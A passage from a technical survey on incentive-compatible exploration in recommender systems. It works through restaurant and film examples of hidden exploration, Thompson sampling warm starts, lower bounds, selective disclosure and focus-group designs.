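∫ (x − 0.4) dx, from 0.8 to 1 = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1

The gain exceeds the loss by 0.092. Diner 3 hears "B" with probability 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52, so B's expected advantage given the recommendation is 0.092/0.52, or about 0.18. If diner 3 hears "A", they can infer that diner 2 found B worthless. The platform therefore knows both qualities after three diners, whatever those qualities are.

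Diner 2 is indifferent at a cutoff of 0.8, so the scheme depends on how people break ties. Mansour and colleagues assume that users break them in favour of the recommendation. Slivkins assumes that they choose the option with the higher prior mean, in which case diner 2 would stay with A. Chakarov and colleagues avoid the problem by lowering the cutoff to 0.799, which gives B an expected advantage of 0.0005.

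A designer can leave a larger margin. With a cutoff of 0.7, diner 2 expects B to be better by 0.05. For diner 3, the gain is 0.182 and the loss 0.135, so the platform still learns both qualities after three diners. Any cutoff between about 0.58 and 0.8 gives the same result. A lower cutoff makes the recommendation more attractive to diner 2 and less attractive to diner 3, so a cautious designer would avoid both ends of the range.

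The scheme also changes who pays for exploration. With a cutoff of 0.8, the average meal quality is:

| Diner | Full disclosure | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| 4 and later | 0.628 | 0.700 |

The maximum possible average is 0.7. Over a thousand diners, total Bayesian regret is therefore about 0.5 with recommendations and 72 with full disclosure.

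Mansour and colleagues describe incentive compatibility as a guarantee of fairness, because nobody expects to do worse than they would by ignoring the platform and choosing on the prior alone. This holds in the table, where nobody's average falls below 0.5. But diner 2 would have gained 0.08 from reading diner 1's report, and the scheme denies them this gain to benefit later diners. Whether that is acceptable depends on what users are entitled to know. Mansour and colleagues point out that organizers of clinical trials already withhold interim results, because doctors and patients who saw them might favour the treatment that was ahead.

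### What the optimal scheme looks like in general

Kremer and colleagues prove that the optimal policy always uses rising cutoffs. Each user in turn tries the unfamiliar option if the familiar option's payoff falls in a range above the previous user's, and each range extends as far as the incentive condition allows. Starting with low payoffs is best because the incentive condition limits a user's expected loss from exploring, and users give up less by exploring when the familiar option's payoff is low. The platform can therefore explore in more cases for the same expected loss.

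The number of users who explore stays bounded however many users arrive. Exploration that covers every possible quality of A has an expected loss of 0.1, the difference between the prior means. Diner 2's gains and losses cancel out, so later diners must absorb the whole 0.1. Diner 3 can absorb up to 0.192, so one more explorer is enough. Other problems may need several more, but each can absorb at least as much as the one before, because the platform knows more by then.

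With few users, some exploration is not worth its cost even if users would accept it. If A's quality is x and T diners arrive in total, sending diner t to B pays off only if

(T − t) · 0.4 · (1 − x) ≥ x − 0.4

The left side is the expected gain to later diners and the right side is diner t's expected loss. For diner 3, the two sides are equal at x = 0.84 when T is 10 and at 0.9985 when T is 1,000. With only ten diners, the platform should therefore stop exploring if A's quality is above 0.84.

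Users who don't know their place in line are easier to persuade. Suppose diners 2 to 1,000 know only that they are not first. The platform can then send diner 2 to B whatever A's quality is, because a diner who is told to try B is very unlikely to be diner 2. Kremer and colleagues show that the outcome improves as users' information about their position becomes coarser. But coarser information also gives users a reason to find out their position. A platform can avoid this by using the scheme designed for users who know their position.

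For more than two options, the optimal policy is known only in special cases. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, solve one where payoffs are fixed, the option with the highest prior mean can have any payoff between −1 and 1, and every other option pays either −1 or 1. Their policy finishes exploring options with higher prior means before it starts on those with lower ones. For each option, it randomly picks in advance one user who may have to explore it, and it never picks the same user for two options. A simpler algorithm would instead randomize independently for each user.

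### Hiding exploration when results are noisy

A restaurant's meals vary, so one visit does not reveal its quality. Kremer and colleagues extend their scheme to random rewards, but the extended scheme explores on a fixed schedule. Mansour and colleagues adapt exploration to the results, which reduces worst-case regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T. Their basic method hides a small amount of exploration among many ordinary recommendations.

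Slivkins gives a simple version:

1. Recommend A to the first N₀ users and record the results.
2. For each later user, decide at random whether to explore, with probability ε, without telling the user.
3. When exploring, ask an ordinary bandit algorithm for an arm, recommend it and return the result to the algorithm.
4. Otherwise, recommend the arm with the highest expected reward, given the results of the initial phase and of all exploration so far.

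To see how large ε can be, let G be B's expected advantage over A after the initial phase:

G = E[μ_B − μ_A | results of the first N₀ rounds]

Let E[G; G > 0] be the average of G with negative values counted as zero. It measures how much a user can expect to gain when the platform switches to B because A has disappointed. The policy is BIC if

ε < ⅓ · E[G; G > 0]

In the restaurant example, one meal at A reveals its quality x, so N₀ = 1 and G = 0.4 − x. The integral of 0.4 − x from 0 to 0.4 is 0.08, and a third of this is about 0.027. The platform may therefore explore with about 2.7% of diners.

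This limit is very cautious, as the proof shows. Consider a diner who hears "B". Ordinary recommendations contribute (1 − ε) × 0.08 to B's expected advantage. Exploration can do the most harm if the bandit algorithm picks B whenever A looks better and A whenever B looks better. Since the integral of x − 0.4 from 0.4 to 1 is 0.18, exploration then contributes −ε × 0.18. The sum is positive if ε is below 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. For a general prior, the same calculation gives

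E[G; G > 0] > ε · (2 E[G; G > 0] + μ_A⁰ − μ_B⁰)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bracket cannot exceed 3, so Slivkins replaces it with 3 to get a rule that is easy to state. In the example, the bracket is 0.26, so this simplification alone reduces the permitted rate from 31% to 2.7%.

The limit on ε rises to 44% if the algorithm always recommends B when it explores. Exploration then includes cases where A's quality is below 0.4 and B is the right choice. These cases add 0.08 to the expected value of an exploratory recommendation, so its expected loss is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1. The condition becomes (1 − ε) × 0.08 ≥ ε × 0.1, which holds up to ε = 0.08/0.18.

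The original algorithm of Mansour and colleagues gives the same figure in another form. It divides users into phases of L, picks one at random in each phase to try B, and recommends the better-looking arm to the rest. With two arms and enough initial samples, this is BIC if

L ≥ 1 + (μ_A⁰ − μ_B⁰) / E[G; G > 0]

In the example, L must be at least 1 + 0.1/0.08 = 2.25, and 1/2.25 is 44%. Because phases contain whole numbers of diners, the platform would use phases of three and explore with one diner in each.

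When A's quality is above 0.4, it takes an average of about 37 diners to get the first trial of B at a rate of 2.7%, but between two and three at 44%. A designer who trusts the prior should therefore calculate the limit directly and keep the one-third rule as a check.

Even at 44%, hidden exploration is less efficient than the optimal scheme. It explores at the same rate whether A's quality is 0.5 or 0.95, and diner 2 tries B with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44, or about 67%. The optimal scheme reaches 80% by exploring only when A's quality is lowest. However, hidden exploration also works when results are noisy, a case for which Kremer and colleagues leave the optimal policy as an open problem.

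A rate that is safe just after the initial phase stays safe. E[G; G > 0] cannot fall as the platform collects more data, because better information makes switching to B more valuable. In the example, it starts at 0.08 and approaches 0.2 as the platform becomes certain of both qualities. The designer can therefore set ε once or use a more elaborate version that raises it over time.

### Turning any bandit algorithm into one that users will follow

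Mansour and colleagues call their method a black-box reduction because it makes any bandit algorithm BIC without changing its internal workings. The algorithm receives only the results of its own rounds, so it runs as it would without incentives, but more slowly. In the remaining rounds, users get recommendations that are at least as good on average as the algorithm's own.

Slivkins bounds the resulting Bayesian regret over T rounds by

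N₀ + (1/ε) · E[R(N)]

where N is the number of exploration rounds after the initial phase, about εT, and R(N) is the algorithm's own Bayesian regret over that many rounds. If R(N) grows as √N, the second term grows as √(T/ε). Regret is still sublinear and has the standard growth rate, but at ε = 2.7% it may be about six times larger than without incentives. Priors that allow only a tiny ε make this factor very large. The initial phase has a cost of its own, which needs a separate estimate.

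With more than two arms, a user who is recommended C might prefer A or B, so C must look better than both. In Mansour and colleagues' algorithm, the platform first collects samples of every arm, one arm at a time, from the highest prior mean to the lowest. It mixes these trials with recommendations of the best arm found so far. This works if every arm has some chance of looking clearly best after enough samples of the arms with higher prior means. The sampling phases must be longer if that chance is small or if the arm would lead by only a small margin.

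The reduction also works if the platform observes each user's characteristics or learns more from a choice than its reward. For example, a restaurant review may reveal the diner's tastes, which the bandit algorithm can use. The platform can also explore for purposes other than finding the best arm. Mansour and colleagues mention a planner that wants to identify the worst options so that regulators can remove them. Users would normally avoid those options, but the platform can still collect data on them through hidden exploration.

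### When no recommendation can work

All of these methods work only if A might disappoint. They fail in the original restaurant example because diners already know A's rate, so further meals there can't make B look any better. G is always 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in that case, so the permitted exploration rate is zero.

For two arms, the general condition is that B must have a positive probability of looking better than A after some finite number of samples of A:

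P( E[μ_B − μ_A | n samples of A] > 0 ) > 0 for some n

Without this condition, no BIC policy ever gets a user to B, provided that users choose A when the two look equally good. The proof is by induction on the number of users:

1. User 1 chooses A, because A has the higher prior mean and the platform has no data.
2. Suppose that the first t users have all chosen A. The platform's data then consist of t samples of A. Its next recommendation can depend only on these samples and on random numbers, which carry no information about the restaurants.
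3. Let U be the event that the platform recommends B to user t + 1. B's expected advantage given U is an average of E[μ_B − μ_A | t samples of A] over the results that lead to U.
4. If the condition fails, this expectation is never positive for any results, so its average isn't positive either. User t + 1 therefore chooses A, and the induction continues.

The proof that the condition is necessary covers every messaging policy, because the revelation principle reduces each one to recommendations. The condition is also sufficient, because when it holds, E[G; G > 0] is positive for some N₀ and hidden exploration works.

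If the two qualities are independent, the condition reduces to P(μ_A < μ_B⁰) > 0, meaning that A might turn out to be worse than B's prior mean. If that mean is 0.4, the condition holds when A's quality can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but not when it is certain to be at least 0.5. A designer can check the condition by asking whether any plausible run of bad results would make users give up their favourite. It is harder to meet for well-established favourites, because years of experience may have ruled out a serious disappointment.

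When the qualities of A and B are correlated, a bad result at A may also lower users' expectations of B. Slivkins gives the case in which A's quality is independent of the difference in quality between A and B. Results at A then give no information about that difference, so recommendations can never persuade users to try B, however bad A turns out to be.

When the condition fails, the platform can't rely on recommendations based on past users' choices. It could instead pay people to try B or get information about B from another source.

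### How many users can try a new product

In the restaurant example, users follow a recommendation of B because A may have turned out worse than expected. Users can also find a recommendation credible because the platform may have learned something good about the unfamiliar option itself. Che and Hörner (2015) study this case in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, where a platform recommends a newly released product such as a film.

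The film is either good, with a value of 1 to each viewer, or bad, with a value of 0. Viewers initially think it is good with probability p₀, and watching takes time or money worth c to each of them. If p₀ is below c, nobody watches without further information. Viewers arrive in a steady stream, decide once and leave, and can't see what earlier viewers did.

If the film is good, the platform receives conclusive news of this at rate λ(ρ + α), where α is the share of viewers currently trying the film and ρ represents other sources, such as the platform's own research or fans who would watch anyway. A bad film never produces such news, so while no news arrives, the platform's belief p that the film is good falls from p₀.

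Once good news arrives, the platform recommends the film to everyone. Until then, it recommends the film to a share α of viewers, which Che and Hörner call spamming. A viewer who gets a recommendation doesn't know which situation applies. Let g be the probability that good news has arrived by now. Watching is worthwhile if

( g + (1 − g) · α · p ) / ( g + (1 − g) · α ) ≥ c

The left side is the probability that the film is good, given a recommendation. Because beliefs must average out to the prior, g + (1 − g)p = p₀. Substituting this and solving for α gives the largest share of viewers that the platform can persuade without news:

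α ≤ (p₀ − p)(1 − c) / ( (1 − p₀)(c − p) )

At release, p equals p₀ and the share is zero, because no news can have arrived yet and a recommendation therefore carries no information. The share then rises because viewers think it increasingly likely that good news has arrived, even if none has.

The optimal policy uses this maximum share until p falls to a threshold p*, and then stops recommending the film unless good news arrives. At the threshold, the expected loss to one more viewer who tries the film, c − p, equals the expected benefit to later viewers. That benefit is smaller if the platform would soon get the news from other sources.

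In one of Che and Hörner's numerical examples, the prior is 1/2 and the cost is 2/3. The share starts at zero, reaches about 20% after one unit of time and peaks at about 31% after 1.8 units. At that point p has fallen to 0.35 and the share drops to zero. A platform that could assign viewers would send all of them to the film from the start and reach the same threshold after 0.6 units. The incentive condition therefore makes learning about three times slower but does not change the value of p at which the platform stops recommending the film. The published version, *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018), describes the same gradual rise followed by a complete stop.

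Without other sources of news (ρ = 0), the share stays at zero permanently, because nobody watches the film, so no news can arrive, and viewers know this. Research by the platform's own staff replaces some trials by viewers and makes recommendations more credible, so more viewers are willing to try the film early on. In the paper's examples, a higher ρ greatly shortens the time to reach the threshold.

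If everyone sees the same recommendation, as with a public rating, the platform can't recommend the film to only some viewers. Instead, it picks a random time to start recommending the film without news, and continues until its belief reaches p*. Learning is slower on average than with private recommendations.

If viewers can wait, they have a reason to let others try the film first. The best policy then starts with a period in which the platform releases no information, so that some news can accumulate. The platform next recommends the film to many viewers at once, then gradually reduces the share who get the recommendation, which removes the advantage of waiting for other people's results.

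Viewers may also differ in how much they lose from a wasted evening. If the platform can observe this, it can recommend the film more often to people who would lose little. If it can't, Che and Hörner find that full transparency may be the best policy.

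## Collecting the first data and estimating what it costs

Hidden exploration keeps regret growing at the usual rate, but the rate alone does not show how many users a platform needs. With K arms and a gap of Δ between the best two, Mansour and colleagues bound the regret of their main algorithm by

c_P + c₀ · min( (K/Δ) log T, √(KT log T) )

The constant c₀ is the same for every problem, while c_P depends on the users' prior and can be arbitrarily large, even with two arms. Ordinary bandit algorithms have a similar bound without c_P. Because c_P does not grow with T, the algorithm's regret grows at the best possible rate however large c_P is. But if c_P were 50,000, for example, the bound would be useless to a platform with 10,000 users.

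In some examples c_P also grows exponentially with the number of arms. Hidden exploration of an unpopular arm relies on all the more popular arms performing worse than expected. If there are 20 of these, each with an independent even chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is about one in a million. Mansour and colleagues conjectured that exponential growth in the number of arms was unavoidable. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, by Sellke and Slivkins, shows that the number of rounds needed typically grows only polynomially with the number of arms, but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs.

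### Why Thompson sampling becomes worth following

In Sellke and Slivkins's approach, the platform first collects a fixed number of samples of each arm and then switches permanently to ordinary Thompson sampling, which is BIC from that point on.

The original restaurant example, where A's rate is 0.6 and B's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, shows why data have this effect. Recommendations alone can't get anyone to try B, but suppose the platform's staff have eaten there. A diner who is recommended B will go if the probability that B is good is at least 2/3, because B's expected rate is then at least 0.6.

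With no data, Thompson sampling recommends B half the time whether or not B is good, so the recommendation carries no information and diners ignore it. After one staff visit, the platform's probability that B is good is 0.8 if the meal was good and 0.2 if it was bad, and each result is equally likely. Thompson sampling recommends B with that same probability, so overall it recommends B with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability that B is good and is recommended is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The chance that B is good, given the recommendation, is therefore 0.34/0.5 = 68%, which is just enough for diners to follow it. After two visits it is 76%, and with more visits it approaches 100%.

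For any number of arms with independent priors, let m_i be the platform's current estimate of arm i and P_i its current probability that i is the best arm. Thompson sampling recommends i with probability P_i, so users prefer i to another arm j if

E[ (m_i − m_j) · P_i ] ≥ 0

The proof that this eventually holds has four steps:

1. Without data, the left side is the difference in prior means times the prior probability that i is best. It is negative if i has the lower prior mean.
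2. More data never lower the left side. A good result at i raises both m_i and P_i, and a bad one lowers both, so the expected value of their product rises. A good result at j raises m_j and lowers P_i, which has the same effect on the left side.
3. With perfect knowledge, P_i is 1 when i is best and 0 otherwise. The left side is then positive, because it averages i's lead over j in the cases where i is best.
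4. Estimation errors shrink as samples accumulate, so after enough samples the left side is close to its value under perfect knowledge.

The number of samples of each arm that the proof requires is

N = C · log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the smallest value of E[(μ_i − μ_j)₊] over all pairs of arms, δ is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is best, and C is an unspecified constant. The notation (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the restaurant example ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, so the formula gives 69 samples even with C set to 1, when a single visit to B is enough. A designer who knows the prior should therefore check the incentive condition directly, as in the example.

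If all prior means are equal, the left side starts at zero and never falls, so Thompson sampling is BIC from the first user. Otherwise, the platform must fix the switching time in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough samples, the timing could reveal how the arms had performed, and users might then refuse a recommendation.

### Why the loss is additive

The required number of samples does not depend on T. If collecting them takes T₀ rounds, the platform loses at most T₀ in those rounds and then has the usual Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, of order √(KT). Incentives therefore add a one-time loss that does not grow with T.

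The black-box reduction from the previous section instead multiplies regret by a factor, which was about six in the example with an exploration rate of 2.7%. With two arms and a million users, √(KT) is about 1,400, so a factor of six adds about 7,000 to regret, ignoring other constants. With a hundred million users, it adds about 70,000. A warm start of 1,000 rounds would add at most 1,000 in both cases.

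The warm start often requires only a modest number of samples. If all priors come from a fixed finite list and every arm has some chance of disappointing, the number of samples per arm grows at most linearly with K. For Beta priors whose two parameters stay below a fixed limit, it grows only as log K. A platform could therefore buy the samples, or subsidize them with an entry fee from each restaurant that joins.

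### Letting exploration pay for more exploration

A platform that has to collect the samples through recommendations needs a faster method than hidden exploration at a constant rate. Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm, ExponentialExploration, uses what the platform has already learned about an arm to justify a growing number of trials. It works in phases of N users who all get the same treatment, and it explores the arms one at a time, from the highest prior mean to the lowest. With two arms it runs as follows:

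1. Send the first N users to A.
2. Create a small probability p that B has been explored. The opening comes from the event that A's first few results are all bad, after which users are willing to try B. The algorithm balances this case against occasional trials in other cases, so that p is the same whatever the arms' true rates are.
3. In each later phase, if B has already been explored, recommend whichever arm did better in its first N samples. If B has not been explored, explore it with a small probability and otherwise recommend the arm that looks best.
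4. Repeat until p reaches 1.

The third step works because a user who is recommended B does not know whether B has been explored. If it has, the recommendation is informed and B's expected advantage is well above zero. Let λ be that advantage, with phases in which the algorithm recommends A counted as zero. Informed recommendations contribute p · λ to the expected advantage of B. A user can lose at most 1 from a trial, so the algorithm can add new exploration with a total probability of p · λ. This raises p to p(1 + λ), so the next phase can support more exploration.

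Suppose p starts at 0.001 and λ is 0.05. The probability reaches 1 after 142 phases. If every phase added only as much as the first, reaching 1 would take about 20,000.

This compounding also removes most of the cost of having many arms. The event that all 20 popular arms disappoint still has a probability of one in a million, but the algorithm needs it only to get started. Growing p from one in a million to 1 at 5% a phase takes 284 phases. The total number of rounds is at most of order

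K · N · (1/G) · log( 1/(G · p₀) )

where p₀ is the probability of the opening event and G is the smallest expected gain from an arm over any mixture of the arms explored before it. The algorithm sets λ to G/10. A tiny p₀ therefore matters little, but a tiny G makes the collection very slow.

### A lower bound, worked for weak and strong beliefs

Sellke and Slivkins also derive a minimum number of rounds that no BIC policy can beat. Suppose that a policy gets at least one user to B whatever the true rates are, and let n be the number of users it sends there. Adding up the incentive condition over all rounds gives E[n(μ_B − μ_A)] ≥ 0. The most favourable case for the policy is to send one user to B when B is worse and all T users when B is better. Even then,

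T · E[(μ_B − μ_A)₊] ≥ E[(μ_A − μ_B)₊]

and therefore

T ≥ (μ_A⁰ − μ_B⁰) / E[(μ_B − μ_A)₊] − 1

This formula has no unspecified constants, so we can compute actual numbers from it. In the table below, A's prior mean is always 2/3 and B's is always 1/3. The sum of a prior's two parameters measures the strength of the belief. For example, a diner who starts from a uniform belief would need 19 good meals and 9 bad ones to reach Beta(20, 10).

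| Belief about A | Belief about B | E[(μ_B − μ_A)₊] | Minimum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.033 | 9 |
| Beta(8, 4) | Beta(4, 8) | 0.0035 | 93 |
| Beta(20, 10) | Beta(10, 20) | 0.00016 | 2,058 |
| Beta(20, 10) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.015 | 31 |

Raising the strength of both beliefs from 3 to 30 multiplies the minimum by more than 200. For Beta priors with clearly different means, Sellke and Slivkins prove that the minimum grows exponentially with the strength. For bell-shaped priors with variance σ², it grows exponentially with 1/σ², which is again roughly the number of past results the belief represents.

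The last row is closer to a typical launch, in which users know the established option well and the new one hardly at all. A's record sets the limit there. Even 30 bad meals in a row would only lower A's expected rate to 1/3, so nobody can go to B before the 31st user. Sellke and Slivkins show that with two arms, the number of users needed to collect the first data is exponential only in the strength of the weaker belief. It is polynomial in the strength of the stronger one, provided that the prior means are not too close to 0 or 1. With more arms, strong beliefs about two of them can make the number exponential again.

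The minimum of 2,058 is less discouraging than it looks, because even a planner who could assign people to restaurants would not want a trial of B with fewer than about 2,000 users. The user who tries B loses a third of a good meal on average. Even if that single trial revealed both rates exactly, each later user would gain only 0.00016 of a good meal.

The number of rounds that ExponentialExploration needs may be far higher. With all unspecified constants set to 1 for illustration, the paper's formulas give about 1.1 million rounds for the first row and about 10¹⁴ for the third. Sellke and Slivkins did not try to optimize these constants. Unless the priors' variances are very small, their upper bound is at most a fixed power of their lower bound. That is enough to tell polynomial growth from exponential growth, but a designer would still have to simulate the policy on the actual prior to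 decide how many users to plan for.

Many users still get the ordinary best-known recommendation while data is being collected, so those rounds are not wasted. It is an open question whether the resulting regret can avoid the exponential dependence on strength.

### Many options, and options that stay out of reach

With more than two arms, a recommended arm must look at least as good as each alternative, and so at least as good as their average. Suppose a city has 100 established restaurants, each equally likely to have a quality of 1 or 0.2, and a newcomer whose quality is at most 0.5. The average quality of the 100 is very likely to be close to 0.6. A recommendation of the newcomer is credible only if that average is likely to be below 0.5, which requires at least 63 of the 100 to have a quality of 0.2. With A replaced by the average of the established restaurants, the lower bound is 1,277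 users. With 200 established restaurants, it is about 77,000.

Whether this happens depends on how the newcomer's best possible quality compares with the highest prior mean among the arms. For a fixed finite list of priors, Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of rounds is polynomial in K if every arm has some chance of exceeding the highest prior mean on the list. If some arm has no such chance, the number can be exponential in K. The newcomer is such an arm, but it is the best restaurant only if all 100 others are bad, so the platform loses almost nothing by leaving it untried.

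When every arm can exceed the highest prior mean, a faster version of the algorithm needs a number of rounds that is linear in K for a fixed number of samples per arm. It picks one arm at random, explores it thoroughly and then hides trials of all the others among the informed recommendations of that arm. A user who is recommended an arm can't tell whether it is the thoroughly explored one or one being tried out.

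Some arms remain out of reach however many users arrive. If the priors are independent, and apart from a few degenerate cases, a BIC policy can explore arm i if and only if

P( μ_j < μ_i⁰ ) > 0 for every other arm j

This is the two-arm condition from the previous section, applied to every pair. Suppose A's quality is certain to be at least 0.5, while B and C have prior means of 0.45 and 0.55. C can get its first visitor if A might be worse than 0.55. B can never get a visitor, because its expected quality stays at 0.45 until somebody tries it, and A's expected quality can't fall below 0.5. Results at C don't help, since they provide no information about A or B.

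A single favourite therefore rules out exploring any new option whose prior mean is below the favourite's worst possible quality. The platform can still run the same algorithms on the remaining options.

### Correlated beliefs, bundles and options described by features

The assumption of independent beliefs does not hold in real catalogues. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) shows that a warm start also works when beliefs about different options are correlated, with essentially the same formula for its size. The paper's method, filtered posterior sampling, draws a guess about all options from current beliefs, as Thompson sampling does, and then uses a fixed, public rule to turn that guess into a message for the user.

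The platform can send a complete ranking instead of a single recommendation. A diner whose first choice is closed, or who doesn't eat fish, can then take the highest-ranked restaurant that suits them, without the platform needing to know why. More informative messages require more data. With independent uniform beliefs about K options, single recommendations need no warm start, because the prior means are equal. For rankings, Kalvit and colleagues prove that on the order of K³ log K samples of each option are enough, or about 2,300 each for ten options if the constant is 1.

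The incentive guarantee depends only on the warm-start data, so it still holds if some later users ignore their recommendations. UCB and greedy choice also provably become BIC after enough initial samples. The number proven sufficient is larger than for Thompson sampling, and for UCB it grows with log T. These are only upper bounds, so they suggest but do not prove that Thompson sampling needs less data.

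Some platforms recommend bundles, such as a set of articles or a route made up of road segments. Hu and colleagues study bundles of d basic items, where the platform sees how each item in a chosen bundle performed. With 30 items and bundles of 5, the platform only needs samples of the 30 items, even though there are 142,506 possible bundles. The number of samples needed per item is polynomial in d under mild conditions on the priors. Kalvit and colleagues extend the result to correlated beliefs about the items.

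Other platforms use the linear model described earlier, with d features for each option. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) shows that Thompson sampling becomes BIC here too after enough initial data, but that collecting the data can take a number of rounds exponential in d. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) shows that the number of rounds is no longer exponential in d if the available options fill a ball.

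The shape of the option set matters because it determines how the best option changes with new information. In Sellke's hard example, the options form a solid with flat faces and corners, and the favourite is a corner. After a small change in beliefs, that corner is still the best option, so users keep choosing it and the platform learns nothing new. On a ball, any change in beliefs moves the best option slightly, so recommending the best option to users also produces a little exploration.

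Schiffer and Sellke's algorithm starts with a recommendation that points very slightly in an unexplored direction, uses the data to find one that points at least twice as far, and repeats. If the first step has size 2⁻⁵⁰, about 50 doublings are enough. The result suits options that a platform can adjust continuously, such as the mixture of genres in a playlist, better than a list of fixed products. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes. Combining the algorithm with Thompson sampling is only approximately incentive compatible unless the options are well separated.

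*Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) covers problems in which each user makes a series of choices, and each choice affects the situation the user faces next. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper's BIC algorithm collects the first data in such problems, and one of the methods for bundles builds on it.

For all but the last of these problems, the cost of collecting the warm start through recommendations grows as follows:

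| Problem | Number of rounds | Status of any exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate options, strong beliefs about two or more | Exponential in the strength of beliefs | Proved unavoidable when their prior means clearly differ |
| Separate options, one unable to exceed the highest prior mean | Exponential in the number of options | Proved unavoidable for some priors |
| Bundles of d items | At most exp(O(d)) in a standard special case, exp(O(d³)) in general | Upper bounds only |
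| d features, options with corners | Exponential in d | Proved unavoidable for some priors |
| d features, options filling a ball | Polynomial in d | None |

Bundles need only a small warm start, but collecting it may be slow, so data from outside the recommender are especially valuable for them. Calculating any of these amounts requires knowing users' prior beliefs. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026), however, does not assume a known common prior, and instead makes following recommendations an approximate equilibrium.

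## Choosing a scheme when users' beliefs and outside information are unknown

A platform seldom knows what its users believed before it advised them, or what they have heard elsewhere. The recommendation schemes described so far depend on both. They rest on five assumptions:

- The platform and all users share one prior, and the platform knows it. In the scheme that recommends B when A's quality is at most 0.8, diner 2 goes to B because the two restaurants then look equally good. If diners give B a 30% chance of being good instead of 40%, diner 2 refuses.
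- Users know nothing about past results beyond what the platform tells them.
- Users reason as exact Bayesians.
- Users believe that the platform will keep to its announced policy.
- Users follow a recommendation when they are indifferent.

One version of Mansour and colleagues' algorithm needs only the order of the arms' prior means and some bounds on the rewards. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* points out that users must still agree on that order, and that their beliefs about different arms must be independent. Three other approaches assume less about users' beliefs, but each gives up something different.

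### Showing each user part of the record

A platform can show users real reviews instead of a bare recommendation, as long as it doesn't show everyone all of them. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) design schemes of this kind in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*. Before the first user arrives, the platform fixes whose results each user will see, so it can't pick out reviews that favour one option. It also ensures that a user who sees another user's result sees everything the other user saw.

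These rules let users take the reviews at face value. Suppose diner 5 sees that diner 3 went to B. If diner 3 had read reviews hidden from diner 5, the choice would be evidence of what those reviews said, and diner 5 would have to decide how much weight to give it. The rules prevent this, so a Bayesian diner reaches the same beliefs as if all the earlier choices had been fixed in advance, and doesn't need to know why the platform arranged the reviews as it did.

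Users also don't have to be Bayesians. Once the number of reviews of an arm, n, reaches a threshold N_est, a user's estimate may differ from the average review by up to 1/(16√n), for any reason. Below the threshold the estimate can be anything, except that an arm with no reviews must get at least 1/3. A large N_est therefore represents strong initial beliefs. The arms' true means must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. The platform doesn't need to know any user's beliefs or biases. However, the allowed difference is only about 0.006 after 100 reviews, so well-informed users have to be nearly unbiased.

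### Focus groups

The simplest design divides early users into many small focus groups. Members see only the results of earlier members of their own group. Users who arrive after the groups have finished see the complete record.

Suppose that a meal is good with probability 0.6 at restaurant A and 0.65 at restaurant B. Diners judge each restaurant by its average, assume 1/2 if it has no reviews, and choose A in a tie. If they all share one public record, they leave A only when its bad meals outnumber its good ones. This ever happens with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so there is a 1/3 chance that nobody ever tries B. If the first 200 diners are instead split into 100 pairs and see only their own pair's reviews, the second diner in each pair tries B whenever the first has a bad meal, which happens with probability 0.4. The pairs produce about 40 trials of B, and the chance that they produce none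 is less than one in 10²².

Forty trials are too few to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably, so a platform with more users needs more groups. But members of the groups choose with very little information, so each additional group adds regret. Immorlica and colleagues therefore use about T^(2/3) groups for T users, and regret also grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a million users, ignoring constants but including the logarithmic factor, this gives about 24,000 groups. If the groups are pairs, they contain 48,000 people, and the other 95% of users see the full history.

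The groups must be kept separate. If everyone can see about √(log T) early diners, for instance because they are celebrities, there is a constant probability that all later diners choose the worse restaurant. For a million users, √(log T) is about four. Delayed reviews can also cause problems, because several members of a group may choose the same restaurant before any results come in, and one bad meal may then not be enough to outweigh their combined reviews.

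The result for focus groups still holds if members have contact with a few outsiders, as long as the outsiders don't outnumber the members and no two groups share an outsider. A platform can also put families and friends in the same group, so that they are less likely to notice two different averages for one restaurant.

### Aggregators and interlaced levels

A fixed exploration schedule usually gives regret that grows as T^(2/3). Improving on this rate requires exploration that adapts to the results, even though the platform has already fixed whose results each user sees. For two arms, Immorlica and colleagues do this by adding a middle level of users, called group aggregators. Their scheme divides the focus groups into separate collections and shows each set of aggregators the results of one collection.

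Suppose a collection contains 400 trials of each restaurant, with success rates near one half. If the true gap is 0.2, the better restaurant has the higher average in practically every collection, so all aggregators go there and exploration stops. If the gap is 0.01, the worse restaurant leads by luck in about 39% of collections, and the aggregators who see those collections go to it while the others go to the better one. Both restaurants therefore get many more trials when the difference is hard to see. Everyone in the third level sees all the results, and regret falls to about T^(4/7).

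More levels bring the rate closer to the optimum. With L levels, regret is of order T^γ, up to logarithmic factors, where

γ = 2^(L−1) / (2^L − 1)

Regret grows roughly as T^(4/7) with three levels and T^(8/15) with four. About log log T levels are enough to bring this down to roughly √T. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 10,000 with two levels, 2,700 with three and 1,000 with the best design.

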